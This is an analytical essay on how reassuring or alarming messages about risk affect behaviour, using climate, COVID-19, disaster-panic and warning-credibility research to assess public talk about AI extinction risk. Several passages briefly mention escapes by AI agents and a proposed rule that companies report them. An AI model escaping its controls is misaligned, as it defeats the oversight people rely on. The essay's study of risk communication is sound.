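Some climate campaigners prefer to talk about progress because they worry that alarm makes people give up. In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions with a pessimistic one. The optimistic message left people less distressed and made climate change seem less of a risk. As a result, it did less to motivate them to cut emissions.

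Hope can have different effects depending on its source. Kube and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which people who were hopeful because they thought action could help did more for the environment, while people who hoped that scientists were exaggerating did less. Those surveys can't show whether the hope or the behavior came first, since someone who already recycles and avoids flying has a reason to believe that such things help.

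Kube's experiments offer a test of Sandman and Lanard's advice that speakers should give people something to do. Some participants watched a video about the threat of climate change, and others watched the same video followed by one about what individuals can do. Intentions to protect the environment rose by similar amounts in both groups. They also rose in the comparison groups, one of which watched part of the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*, so the rise probably came from the climate projections that everyone read or from answering the same questions twice. The experiments therefore don't support the advice, although a three-minute video is a weak test of it.

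Reassuring talk about AI often resembles the progress message that Hornsey and Fielding tested. When LeCun calls escapes by AI agents preventable, he wants companies to adopt proper safety standards. A listener may instead conclude that engineers have the problem under control and feel less need to demand those standards. An expert could lower that risk by adding that companies have not yet prevented the escapes.

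### What would be a fair panel on AI?

The climate research applies only partly to AI, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about the cause of warming while AI researchers are divided about catastrophe. A programme about AI that gives LeCun half the time may represent the science fairly, depending on the question, whereas giving a climate denier half of a programme misrepresents it.

Whether it is fair to present one speaker on each side depends on the question. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so one speaker on each side of that question would be roughly fair. But 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, so one speaker on each side of that question would make the minority view look as common as the majority view. The survey is too small to determine the right proportions.

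A panel about the probability of extinction has a different problem, because expert opinions lie along a scale. Producers tend to want a lively argument, which favours speakers from the two ends. A viewer who hears 0.1% and 20% and takes the simple average will arrive at about 10%, twice the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 1.6%, roughly a third of that median. A third speaker who thinks the risk is about 5% would show viewers that they don't have to choose between the extremes.

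A presenter could also tell viewers what share of researchers hold each view, an approach that Imundo and Rapp's results support. But a consensus message about AI would probably persuade fewer people than one about climate change. The 77% in Field's survey is well below the 88% that had no added effect on climate beliefs. Like the 5% figure, the 77% figure would also reassure anyone who had assumed researchers were more worried.

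Viewers should give less weight to agreement among AI researchers than to the same percentage of agreement among climate scientists. Climate scientists base their agreement on measurements that other scientists can repeat, whereas a survey about extinction collects forecasts that nobody can check. Expert opinion on AI may also change quickly, and a pairing of opposing experts that is fair in 2026 would become false balance if most experts came to agree.

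## What happened when pandemic risk was played down or overestimated

Nobody yet knows whether reassuring statements about AI have led to deaths. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, two television hosts with similar audiences disagreed about the virus. One warned that it was dangerous and the other played it down, and the deaths that soon followed confirmed the warning. Separately, researchers corrected people who were too afraid of the virus and then observed their behavior.

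### Two hosts on one network

Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity hosted the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, which aired back to back on Fox News and each had about four million viewers a day. Both men were commentators, not experts. In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) compared transcripts from 2019 by computer and found that the two programmes covered much the same topics in much the same way.

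Carlson spent a large part of his programme on the virus on 28 January 2020, more than a month before the first American death, and returned to it throughout February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was also treating it as serious. Carlson was right about the size of the threat, but he wasn't a reliable guide to the virus in general. He later interviewed a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon.

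On 3 April Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed Republicans aged 55 or older, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked when each person had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more often or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. Hannity's viewers were also 11.2 percentage points less likely than other Fox viewers to have changed something before 1 March, while Carlson's were 11.7 points more likely.

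People may have misremembered the date, and those who didn't want to worry may already have preferred Hannity. The survey also didn't ask how dangerous people thought the virus was, so it shows a difference in behaviour but not the beliefs behind it.

### A comparison based on viewing habits

Bursztyn and colleagues next looked at county death records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. More people died of COVID-19 in counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson. But those counties could also have had older residents or worse hospitals. The researchers controlled for many such differences, then looked for something that affected which host people watched but didn't otherwise affect their health.

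They used the hour at which people watch television. Some people turn on the set when they have finished dinner and watch whatever is on their usual channel. If that happens to be during Hannity's hour, and the usual channel is Fox, Hannity gains a viewer who didn't choose him over Carlson. The researchers therefore predicted his local advantage from a product, called an instrument:

$$Z = s \times f$$

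Here *s* is the share of households watching television during Hannity's hour, leaving out those watching Fox, and *f* is the local popularity of Fox News outside the two hosts' hours. Suppose *f* is 40% in two counties, and *s* is 60% in one and 50% in the other. Then *Z* is 0.24 in the first and 0.20 in the second, a gap of 0.04. If *f* were only 10% in both, the same difference in *s* would give a gap of 0.01. Late viewing should therefore help Hannity most where Fox is popular. The study also controlled for *s* and *f* separately, so neither a taste for late television nor a taste for Fox could alone produce the result.

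With this method, where Hannity's lead over Carlson in viewers was one standard deviation above average, deaths were 26% higher by 28 March, 38% higher by 4 April and 33% higher by 11 April, though the last figure is the least certain. The effect on recorded cases peaked in mid-March and then shrank, about a month after the gap between the two programmes had peaked and shrunk. The effect on deaths followed about two weeks later. A lasting difference between Hannity's counties and Carlson's would not easily explain this timing.

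The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simpler comparison, which used actual viewing and the same controls, gave 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the figures from this comparison are too low, partly because viewing data are imprecise, and that the instrument gives more weight to counties with many older people. The higher figures depend on the assumption that the instrument affected deaths only by changing who watched Hannity instead of Carlson. They would be wrong if it also changed what else people watched on Fox. Many counties had recorded few or no deaths by late March, so the percentages apply to small numbers.

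The researchers also had little direct evidence of what people in those counties did differently. Phone location data showed that at most 0.8 percentage points fewer people stayed at home because of the difference in viewing, and a second set of phone data didn't confirm that effect. Survey respondents mostly said they had washed their hands more and avoided crowds, which the phone data didn't measure.

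The study compared the two hosts with each other, so it can't separate the deaths that Hannity's reassurance caused from those that Carlson's warnings prevented. It also doesn't show what a scientist could have done in a single interview, because Hannity spoke to the same people night after night, and many of them trusted programmes like his for facts. In a later experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic about the economy or the pandemic, and let them choose one clip to watch first. Three-quarters of Fox viewers and 60% of viewers of its liberal rival MSNBC chose an opinion programme over straight news. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

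### "Low" for the moment

For much of February 2020, Hannity was closer than Carlson to what officials were telling the public. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's institute for infectious diseases, was among the experts who suggested that the country would probably contain the virus. Articles that have since reviewed Fauci's words include Business Insider's *Trump defends the US's bungled coronavirus response*, the Tribune Chronicle's *As Trump played down virus, health experts' alarm grew* (2020) and *Trump Misquotes Fauci on Coronavirus Threat* (2020). PolitiFact has also reviewed them. The table adds the British announcement, *Statement from the 4 UK Chief Medical Officers on novel coronavirus* (Whitty, Atherton and colleagues, 2020), and the Canadian ratings examined in *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada,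 2021).

| Date in 2020 | What officials said | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Fauci: "a very, very low risk to the United States", though health officials must take it seriously | The first US case was five days old (PolitiFact) |
| 30 January | UK chief medical officers: national risk level up from low to moderate, but no change in the risk to individuals | Cases were increasing in China |
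| 17 February | Fauci: the danger is "minuscule", but "we've got a problem" if tests find hidden cases | The US was planning to test patients with flu-like symptoms in five cities |
| 29 February | Fauci: the risk is "low" and there is "no need" to change daily habits, but "this could change" | Officials were beginning to suspect that the virus was spreading within the US (PolitiFact) |
| January to 15 March | Canada's public health agency: "low" | Canada had 138 confirmed cases on 12 March and 401 on 16 March |

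Most of these statements were defensible as descriptions of the risk on the day officials made them. An American chosen at random on 17 February was very unlikely to catch the virus that day. But people also had to decide whether to book flights for April, and when cases are multiplying, the current risk is a poor guide to the risk weeks later. Canada's confirmed cases almost tripled in four days, doubling about every two and a half days. At that pace, a risk grows tenfold in about nine days.

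The method behind the Canadian ratings had this weakness. Under its guidance, the agency should have assessed whether the disease could become a pandemic and what it would do if it reached Canada, but it never did. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, the agency used a method that was still being piloted, which judged the risk at a single point in time and was meant to trigger a more thorough assessment. The rating changed from "low" to "high" in one step on 16 March. The agency later told members of parliament that it had followed WHO guidance, as openparliament.ca records. At another hearing recorded there, its president, Iain Stewart, accepted that the auditors had identified "a key consideration that was not part of the risk assessment". An expert who calls AI harmless because of what it can't do today is also judging risk at a single point in time.

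The British statement handled the difference better, saying that people's own risk hadn't changed but that governments should prepare for a wider outbreak. But it also expressed confidence that the health service could manage individual cases, which readers could easily mistake for confidence that it could manage an epidemic.

Some officials had privately seen more danger. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that by 16 January he expected a significant pandemic and thought it fairly clear that people were infecting each other. He recalled that when this was raised with his superior, Chris Whitty, the response was to wait and monitor developments (openDemocracy, 2023). Van-Tam was speaking years later, knowing he had been right, but if his memory is accurate, the evidence available in mid-January already supported more concern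 than the public heard. Fauci has explained the slow start differently, telling Fox News that China's false claims about how the virus spread had shaped the rest of the world's sense of the danger for weeks (The Washington Times, 2020).

### Did official reassurance cost lives?

Heather Hallett, chair of the British Covid inquiry, calls February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. She says that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July. She also finds that the UK's four governments relied in part on "misleading assurances" that the country was ready for a pandemic.

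The 23,000 deaths measure the effect of a late lockdown, and they can't simply be attributed to reassuring statements. Ministers also knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus could infect 80% of the population, and Hallett blames them for failing to act on that warning. Her account does show how reassurance can do harm without changing what the public thinks, because a minister who believes the country is well prepared has less reason to hurry.

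No comparable study measures how ordinary people responded to Fauci's or Whitty's words. Everyone in a country could hear the same officials at the same time, so there was no comparison group like Carlson's viewers. People were also hearing from politicians, including Trump, who was saying in mid-February that "we're in very good shape".

The caveats may have reached fewer people than the reassurance. The headline on Fauci's 17 February interview quoted the word "minuscule" but left out his warning about hidden cases. In April, Trump claimed that Fauci had said in late February, "This is no problem. This is going to blow over." Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon claimed that Fauci had said "there's nothing to worry about". Fiske (2020), in *Did Fauci tell U.S. 'not to worry about' coronavirus?*, rated Bannon's version half true, because Fauci had twice told Americans not to worry but had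 added both times that the situation could change. These quotations show how easily "low right now" can be turned into "nothing to worry about", but they don't show what ordinary listeners remembered, because Trump and Bannon had political reasons to leave out the caveats.

### Correcting people who were too afraid

By the second half of March, many Americans had come to overestimate the virus's danger to themselves. Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020), in *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, asked 928 people recruited online how many out of 1,000 infected people of various ages would die. The average answer for people under 40 was about 1.4%, roughly seven times the best estimate at the time, 0.2%. But the median answer for people over 80 was less than half the estimate of 14.8%.

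The economists wondered whether telling people their actual risk might do harm. A young person who overestimates her own danger may wear a mask and avoid crowds, which also protects older people. If she learns that she is fairly safe, she may stop taking these precautions.

The researchers therefore divided participants at random into four groups. One group received no figures. Another learned the death rate for their own age group, which was usually good news. The other two learned this rate as well as the rate for older people, presented to one group as a general figure and to the other as the rate for someone they were close to, such as a grandmother. Everyone could then watch two official videos, one about protecting yourself and one about protecting older people, and give up to 50 cents of their pay to an emergency fund. The researchers secretly recorded how much of the videos people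 watched, because people often act differently from how they say they will respond to a virus.

| What people did | After learning only their own risk | After also learning older people's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the video on protecting yourself | No change, at about 45% | No change |
| Finished the video on protecting older people | Down 9 percentage points | No change |
| Gave to the emergency fund | No change | Up 6.6 percentage points, though this could be chance |

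Giving people lower figures for their own risk reduced their interest in protecting others by more than a quarter, but didn't reduce their interest in protecting themselves. They probably inferred the risk to other age groups from the risk to their own. In a smaller follow-up in May, the median participant who learned only that her own risk was low also lowered her estimate for the elderly, which was already too low, so true information about one risk made her belief about another less accurate. A reassurance about AI that covers only the next few years could similarly lower people's estimates of the risk in later decades.

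In this experiment, once people had both figures, they were as willing as the comparison group to learn how to protect older people. That result supports giving the bad news along with the good, although watching a video of less than three minutes is a very small precaution.

The follow-up also found that giving people the correct figures only partly corrected their beliefs. Participants who had just read that 0.2% of infected people under 40 die still put the figure at nearly 2% on average, compared with 4% among those who hadn't yet read it. Only 6.8% of those who had read it called the information not credible. Abel and colleagues think that many people regard both 0.2% and 2% as "low risk" and see little difference between them. Of all those who received figures, 43% said the risk was about what they had thought, including many whose estimates had been ten times too high. Among those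 who learned only their own risk and said it was higher than expected, 72% had in fact overestimated it.

People's behavior depended more on these impressions than on the size of their original error. Those who felt dread on reading the figures gave more and watched more, while those who said the news was better than expected behaved much like people who had not seen the figures. The groups were small and people chose their own labels, so dread may have been more common among people who were already inclined to help. But the finding is a reason not to judge a reassuring talk about AI only by whether it changes listeners' estimates of the risk. A listener who lowers her estimate from 10% to 1% may feel she has learned nothing new and carry on as before.

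### When a lower estimate makes people more careful

Reassurance can even make people more cautious. For *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They told some participants the low end of expert estimates of how infectious the virus was, told others the high end, and gave the rest no figure. Participants had greatly overestimated how infectious it was, and the experts' figures partly corrected their beliefs. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, which Akesson and colleagues call the "fatalism effect".

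An illustrative calculation shows why such a response can be reasonable. Suppose someone expects to meet 20 infected people and could cut that to 10 by staying home more. The table shows what she would gain under three beliefs about the chance of catching the virus at each meeting.

| Believed chance per meeting | Chance of infection after 20 meetings | After 10 meetings | Gain from staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
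| 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

Lowering people's estimate of a risk can make them more or less careful, depending on their initial estimate. Someone who starts at 50% thinks she is bound to catch the virus, so staying in seems pointless. If an expert persuades her that the figure is 5%, she has a good reason to stay in. If he then persuades her that it is 0.5%, she has much less reason to.

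The effect of a correction also depends on which figure the expert corrects. A precaution's value to someone is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, multiplied by how bad the harm would be. Akesson's figures were about the chance of infection, and a lower figure could make infection seem avoidable. Abel and colleagues corrected beliefs about how deadly an infection was, which made the harm seem smaller but no easier to avoid. This could explain why lower figures encouraged precaution in the first experiment and at best left it unchanged in the second. The two experiments also measured different things. Akesson's participants reported what they were willing to do, and Abel and colleagues found that such reports didn't always match what people did.

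Fatalism could be one reason why few of the voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction rank it among their top issues. If some of them have given up, a talk that cut their estimate from 95% to 30% might lead them to demand more regulation. The same talk might persuade someone at 5% that regulation is unnecessary. But a high estimate doesn't always lead to despair. Someone who gives 95% on the assumption that nobody restrains the AI companies may think that restraining them would greatly reduce the risk, and so has a reason to act that someone who expects disaster whatever governments do lacks. Polls that ask only for the probability don't distinguish between these two people, and no experiment has tested fatalism about AI.

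LeCun's claim that escapes by AI agents are "totally preventable" could give the fatalist a reason to take precautions, since it implies that they work, but the claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous gives her no such reason.

### From a virus to AI

Feedback on COVID-19 came quickly. Hannity and Canada's health agency had both changed their positions by mid-March, when cases and deaths had made their earlier positions hard to defend. False reassurance or exaggerated warnings about AI could go uncorrected for years, because AI has no equivalent of a daily case count and experts disagree about how to interpret incidents such as the Hugging Face hack.

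A short delay also probably matters less for AI than for a pandemic. An infection passes from person to person within days, so a week's difference between Hannity's viewers and Carlson's could matter. If a television audience starts worrying about AI a week late, probably nothing changes. False comfort about AI would do harm over years, for instance by delaying a law until companies have already built systems it was meant to control. That also leaves more time to correct the mistake, if a warning sign comes early enough and people recognise it.

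The largest difference is that in February 2020 anybody could reduce their own chance of falling ill by washing their hands or skipping a concert, while no private habit noticeably reduces the risk of extinction from AI. People can vote, write to a representative or refuse to work on a dangerous project, but almost all the benefit goes to others. In the experiment by Abel and colleagues, these actions are more like watching the video on protecting older people than the one on protecting yourself. It was effort on behalf of others that fell when people learned only that they themselves were fairly safe.

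## Whether panic or complacency costs more

People who play down a danger often say they want to prevent panic. Panic here means fearful behaviour that harms oneself or others and exceeds what the danger warrants. Lying awake worrying about AI doesn't count, and neither does running out of a burning building. Complacency means taking less precaution than the true risk warrants. Reassurance can prevent panic only if frightening news tends to cause it. Sociologists have looked for panic in hundreds of disasters.

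### How people behave when they are terrified

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, whose staff had done more than 535 field studies of natural and technological disasters by 1993. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (1993), he concluded that wild flight, aimless running and hysterical breakdown are "extremely rare if not actually nonexistent" when disaster strikes a community. Survivors are frightened, but they search for relatives and pull strangers out of the rubble, typically making over 90% of the rescues themselves. They also tend to seek safety sensibly when they get a credible warning.

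His fellow sociologist Lee Clarke reexamined cases that people remember as panics. In one, a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club, about 1,200 people were in a room with three exits. Clarke writes in *Panic* (2002) that most of them lined up calmly. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and flames came in, but they didn't attack the people in front of them. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke blames the building's layout and thinks more would have escaped if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. Two years later, 11 people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. People near those who had fallen formed a cordon to protect them, but the crowd behind couldn't see this and kept moving forward.

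By 2002 the center had made nearly 700 field studies, and Quarantelli told Clarke he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. The finding also depends on a strict definition. Many people would say diners who scream and climb over tables are panicking, while Clarke counts them as frightened people trying to escape a fire. But a looser definition wouldn't help those who defend reassurance, because these diners needed to leave faster.

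Quarantelli says people may flee in panic when they face a sudden, direct threat to their lives in a confined space, can still escape by their own efforts, and have nobody around who can help them. A nightclub fire can meet these conditions. Viewers of a television interview about AI face no sudden danger and have no exit to compete for, so a stampede is not a serious worry.

The same difference limits what disaster research can show about AI. Quarantelli and Clarke studied people in physical danger, which usually ended within hours or days. A warning about AI can worry people for years, and they have no safe place to flee to.

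### Officials who expect panic

In 1979, after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, representatives of the power company didn't tell the public or even government officials how serious the accident was. Their reason, which Clarke quotes, was to "ease the level of panic and concern". As a result, people who lived nearby lacked the facts they needed to decide whether to leave.

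Clarke developed this argument with Caron Chess in *Elites and Panic* (2008), which proposes that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. One of their examples is the anthrax attacks of 2001, when somebody posted deadly spores to politicians and journalists. Clarke had already criticised the US government's reluctance to inform the public fully about the attacks. The two call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and a few cases can't show how often officials hold back warnings because they fear panic.

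Officials and reporters can also mistake sensible behaviour for panic. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, there were many reports of looting and mayhem. According to Scientific American, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney and her team concluded that these were "disaster myths". Much of the supposed looting was people taking food for their families and neighbours when shops couldn't accept payment and no rescuers were in sight.

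Reassuring statements can also weaken later warnings. The US Army said it could destroy its old chemical weapons without releasing any chemicals, but mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin escaped. The Army then said nobody nearby had been in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people didn't trust the Army's promises, and Clarke worries that they might not believe the Army in a real emergency either.

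### Where fear does real damage

Bank runs are a better example for people who want to calm the public. Suppose a bank can repay all of its 100 depositors within a year but only 30 of them today. If 50 become afraid and ask for their money today, the bank fails, even though it was sound and each depositor acted sensibly given what the others were doing. Shoppers who expect a shortage can cause one in the same way by buying extra.

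Basak and Zhou (2025) model such situations mathematically in *Panics and Early Warnings*. They propose an authority that promptly announces any disaster it sees coming. Its silence then gives people a good reason to wait, and in the model nobody panics. They compare this to bank stress tests, in which regulators check whether banks could survive a crisis. So even where fear is most destructive, their remedy is a reliable alarm. It works only if people trust the authority to notice trouble and announce it, and AI has no such alarm, as Yudkowsky complained.

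Fear of AI could become self-fulfilling among governments and companies. A government that fears a rival will build superhuman AI first may rush its own project and skip safety tests, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. Warnings that stress how powerful AI will be could make such a race worse, and a sceptic who persuaded both governments that superhuman AI is far off could slow it. This is a stronger argument for reassurance than the fear of public panic, but it applies to a small audience of officials and executives.

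Frightening messages can also distress people without causing panic. During the anthrax scare, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely said that anthrax was a poor military weapon but was having a major psychological impact, which the official response could increase or decrease (HealthDay, *Anthrax Anxiety May Be Worse Than Infection*). At the time, the government was telling Americans to go about their daily business while warning them of more attacks.

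There are signs of similar distress about AI. A survey by Thriveworks, a therapy provider, found that one in four Americans feel anxious about it, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are raising the subject with their therapists. *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025) proposes a name for the anxiety, insomnia and depression that people may suffer when AI threatens their jobs.

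This evidence is thin. Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, and the condition has so far only been proposed. The number of anxious people also doesn't show how many are unable to cope, have harmed themselves or have given up their plans. Quarantelli found that disaster survivors often sleep badly and feel anxious for a while but can usually still work and look after their homes. Fear of AI may last longer, because the threat doesn't pass as a flood does.

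An expert who wants to relieve this distress also needs to know what people are afraid of. Telling a translator that AI won't exterminate humanity doesn't help if she is worried about losing her job.

### When precaution pays

If most frightened people don't panic, the main decision is whether a precaution is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the probability of harm, $C$ the cost of the precaution and $L$ the loss it would prevent. On average, the precaution pays when

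$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Weather scientists use this rule to help people act on forecasts. If protecting a crop from frost costs a tenth of the value of what the frost would destroy, the farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson work out this threshold for bad weather in general.

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The table shows how two reassuring talks affect a listener who follows the rule, and how much better or worse off they leave her on average, depending on the true risk.

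| The talk lowers her estimate | Her decision | Result if the true risk is 5% | Result if the true risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 4% | Takes the precaution either way | No change | No change |
| From 4% to 1% | Drops the precaution | Worse off by 1.5 | Better off by 0.75 |

The first talk changes her estimate by six points but leaves her decision the same, while the second changes her estimate by only three points but reverses her decision. Researchers who measure only how much a talk changes people's estimates can't tell whether it also changed their decisions.

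The formula leaves out distress, which the listener suffers whether or not she takes the precaution. If she is less frightened at 4% than at 10%, the first talk has made her feel better without making her less safe. This is the best result reassurance can have, but to aim for it the speaker needs to know the listener's starting estimate and, roughly, her threshold.

The formula also shows that complacency does more harm than excessive caution when the true risk is above the threshold, and less when it is below. In this example, a needless precaution wastes 1, while skipping a needed one leaves people 49 worse off. But needless precautions are far more common than needed ones when the risk is low. At a true risk of exactly 2%, people who always take the precaution waste a total of 49 over 50 cases, and people who never take it lose an extra 49 in the one case where it was needed, so the two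 policies do equal harm.

### How both sides can use the threshold

The two sides of the AI debate disagree about the costs and losses as well as the probability. Slowing AI down could delay new medicines and higher incomes, so those lost benefits belong in the cost. A precaution may also work only partly. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, include this in a model of people deciding whether to leave a building, since some who leave will be hurt anyway. The formula becomes

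$$p > \frac{C + B}{eL}$$

where $B$ is the value of the lost benefits, $L$ is now the whole loss, and $e$ is the share of it that the precaution prevents. All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The original example | 1 ÷ 50 = 2% |
| Slowing AI also loses benefits worth 4 | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |
| The precaution prevents only a quarter of the loss | 1 ÷ 12.5 = 8% |
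| Both of these | 5 ÷ 12.5 = 40% |
| The disaster would be 20 times as bad | 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1% |
| All three changes together | 5 ÷ 250 = 2% |

A sceptic can accept a 4% chance of disaster and still oppose a slowdown, because he thinks it would mean giving up a lot and that rival companies would carry on anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% can support the same slowdown because she thinks the loss from a disaster would be enormous. Either could change their mind about the policy without changing their estimate of the risk.

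Someone who is unsure of the cost should use its average. If the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is 5, and the threshold in the original example rises from 2% to 10%. If instead the loss is uncertain, and is probably 50 but has a one-in-ten chance of being 5,000, it averages 545, and the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.2%. An unlikely or extreme possibility can dominate either average, so a speaker can get almost any threshold by choosing which possibilities to take seriously.

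The loss from human extinction may be so large that the probability threshold for acting on the risk is close to zero. This is the reasoning behind Price's principle that the worst dangers deserve attention even when they are unlikely. But if AI could save many lives in every future generation, permanently giving it up would also be an enormous loss, so the size of the stakes alone doesn't determine whether panic or complacency is worse.

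The threshold also differs between precautions. Requiring companies to report every escape by an AI agent might cost 0.05 and prevent a loss of 5, which gives a threshold of 1%. A long pause might cost 10 and prevent a loss of 50, which gives 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should then support the reporting requirement and oppose the pause. An expert who only tells her not to worry doesn't help her choose between them, and might make her lose interest in both.

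Some decisions hardly depend on how likely a person thinks extinction is. A student who drops out of university because she fears AI doesn't make anybody safer, however high the risk. She might instead think that a degree is worth less because she may not live to use it, but a degree that would normally repay three times its cost is still worth taking unless she puts the chance of dying first above two-thirds. LeCun's advice to go to college anyway is therefore sound whether she gives extinction a 2% chance or a 50% chance, and it could help her without changing her estimate. A student who fears that AI will take the jobs her degree leads to needs a different answer.

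### Well-meaning people who shade the truth

An expert may know the risk and still not state it plainly. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expect others to call them alarmist and to blame them for wasted resources if nothing happens. This gives experts a personal reason to stay quiet even when the formula favours a warning.

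*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models an agency that cares only about protecting the public. The agency learns about possible disasters before anyone else and decides each time whether to issue a warning. It cannot force anyone to act, so it depends on its reputation, meaning how accurate people believe its information to be. De Véricourt explains in *Warning against a pandemic* that people adjust this belief by comparing each warning with what happens next. The agency therefore has to consider how today's warning will affect the response to the next one.

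In the model, the agency is completely honest only when its reputation is moderate. If its reputation is low, it plays down threats, and it plays them down more as its reputation improves towards the moderate range. If its reputation is high, it sometimes exaggerates, and it exaggerates more as its reputation falls. So a false alarm or a failure to warn doesn't prove that an agency is corrupt or incompetent, since it might be trying to preserve its influence for a worse disaster later.

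The example of WHO prompted the model. Critics accused it of exaggerating when it declared an international emergency over swine flu in 2009, and of acting too late over Ebola in 2014. De Véricourt says it is too early to tell whether the model explains WHO's month-long delay over COVID-19. WHO may have misread the early evidence. In the interview *COVID-19*, Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) mention another possibility, that WHO relied on China for both money and information.

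An authority's values can also distort what it says. In a second model, developed by de Véricourt and Wang with Huseyin Gurkan, governments that put the economy first play down an epidemic, while governments that put health first exaggerate it. Those that value both equally tell the truth, according to ESMT Berlin's *When to downplay the severity of COVID-19* (2021). By analogy, a minister who hopes AI will bring growth has a reason to understate its dangers, and a campaigner who sees little value in AI has a reason to overstate them.

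### When listeners learn to discount

A listener who understands these motives can allow for them. For example, the listener with a 2% threshold may know that an authority warns her about both strong signs of danger, which mean a 5% risk, and weak signs, which mean a 1% risk. If weak signs are twice as common as strong ones, a warning means an average risk of about 2.3%, and she should act. If they are four times as common, the average is only 1.8%, and she should ignore every warning, including those based on strong signs.

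In Rigos and colleagues' evacuation model, an authority that loses less from an evacuation than the people who have to leave their work may order one even on weak evidence. People know this, so they obey only some of the time. Better detection can restore their trust, because the authority then has no reason to order an evacuation when its equipment shows little danger. Making the authority lose more from every evacuation order, whether or not the danger is real, can also work, but it is wasteful.

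Reassurance is less useful to people whose threshold for acting differs from the speaker's. An official who thinks a slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10% may honestly tell everyone not to worry when he puts it at 6%. A listener who would act at 2%, and who knows his threshold, learns only that his estimate is below 10%. If she doesn't know his threshold, she may take his advice and drop a precaution she would have kept if he had told her his estimate.

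Discounting is harder when few false statements are discovered. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study a seller whose public rating falls only when buyers catch him lying. For example, he might sell ten faulty phones, admitting the fault in five and hiding it in five. If buyers discover one of the five lies, his rating reflects five honest descriptions and one lie, so he looks 83% honest when he is 50% honest. If buyers caught only one lie in a hundred, he would look 99% honest. Buyers who know how many lies go undetected can correct the rating, and the seller then gains nothing from managing it.

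An expert who deliberately understates or overstates his estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is unlikely to be caught, like the seller whose lies almost never come to light. If people have listened to him for 20 years without catching him in an error, that doesn't prove he is honest. They can learn more from his statements about events in the next year or two, which they can check.

Giving a number may also protect a speaker's credibility. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game, each time choosing whether to risk losing 100 tokens or pay a smaller fixed amount to avoid the risk. Some saw the probability of a loss before each round, some got flat advice such as "take the risk", and some got both. Flat advice was better at keeping players to the choice that made sense without a forecast, but probabilities were better at getting them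 to switch when they should, partly because flat advice lost more of its influence after false alarms. Giving both kept most of the advantages of each.

Most people do little about the risk of extinction from AI, so "don't worry" is unqualified advice to carry on as before. If people respond to such advice as the students did, they will readily follow it even when it is wrong, and an expert who wants them to act will do better to state a probability.

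## What is lost when a reassurance or a warning proves wrong

In March 2009 an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila, a city in the Apennines, not to worry about earthquakes. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city. The case is unusually well documented because courts spent years deciding whether his words had contributed to any of the deaths.

### A glass of wine in L'Aquila

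Hundreds of small tremors had shaken L'Aquila over several months, and a laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani was frightening people with earthquake predictions based on radon, a gas that escapes from rock. On 31 March the national civil protection department sent a commission of scientists to the city to assess the danger. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the department's head had told a local official by phone that the visit was a "media operation" to reassure the public.

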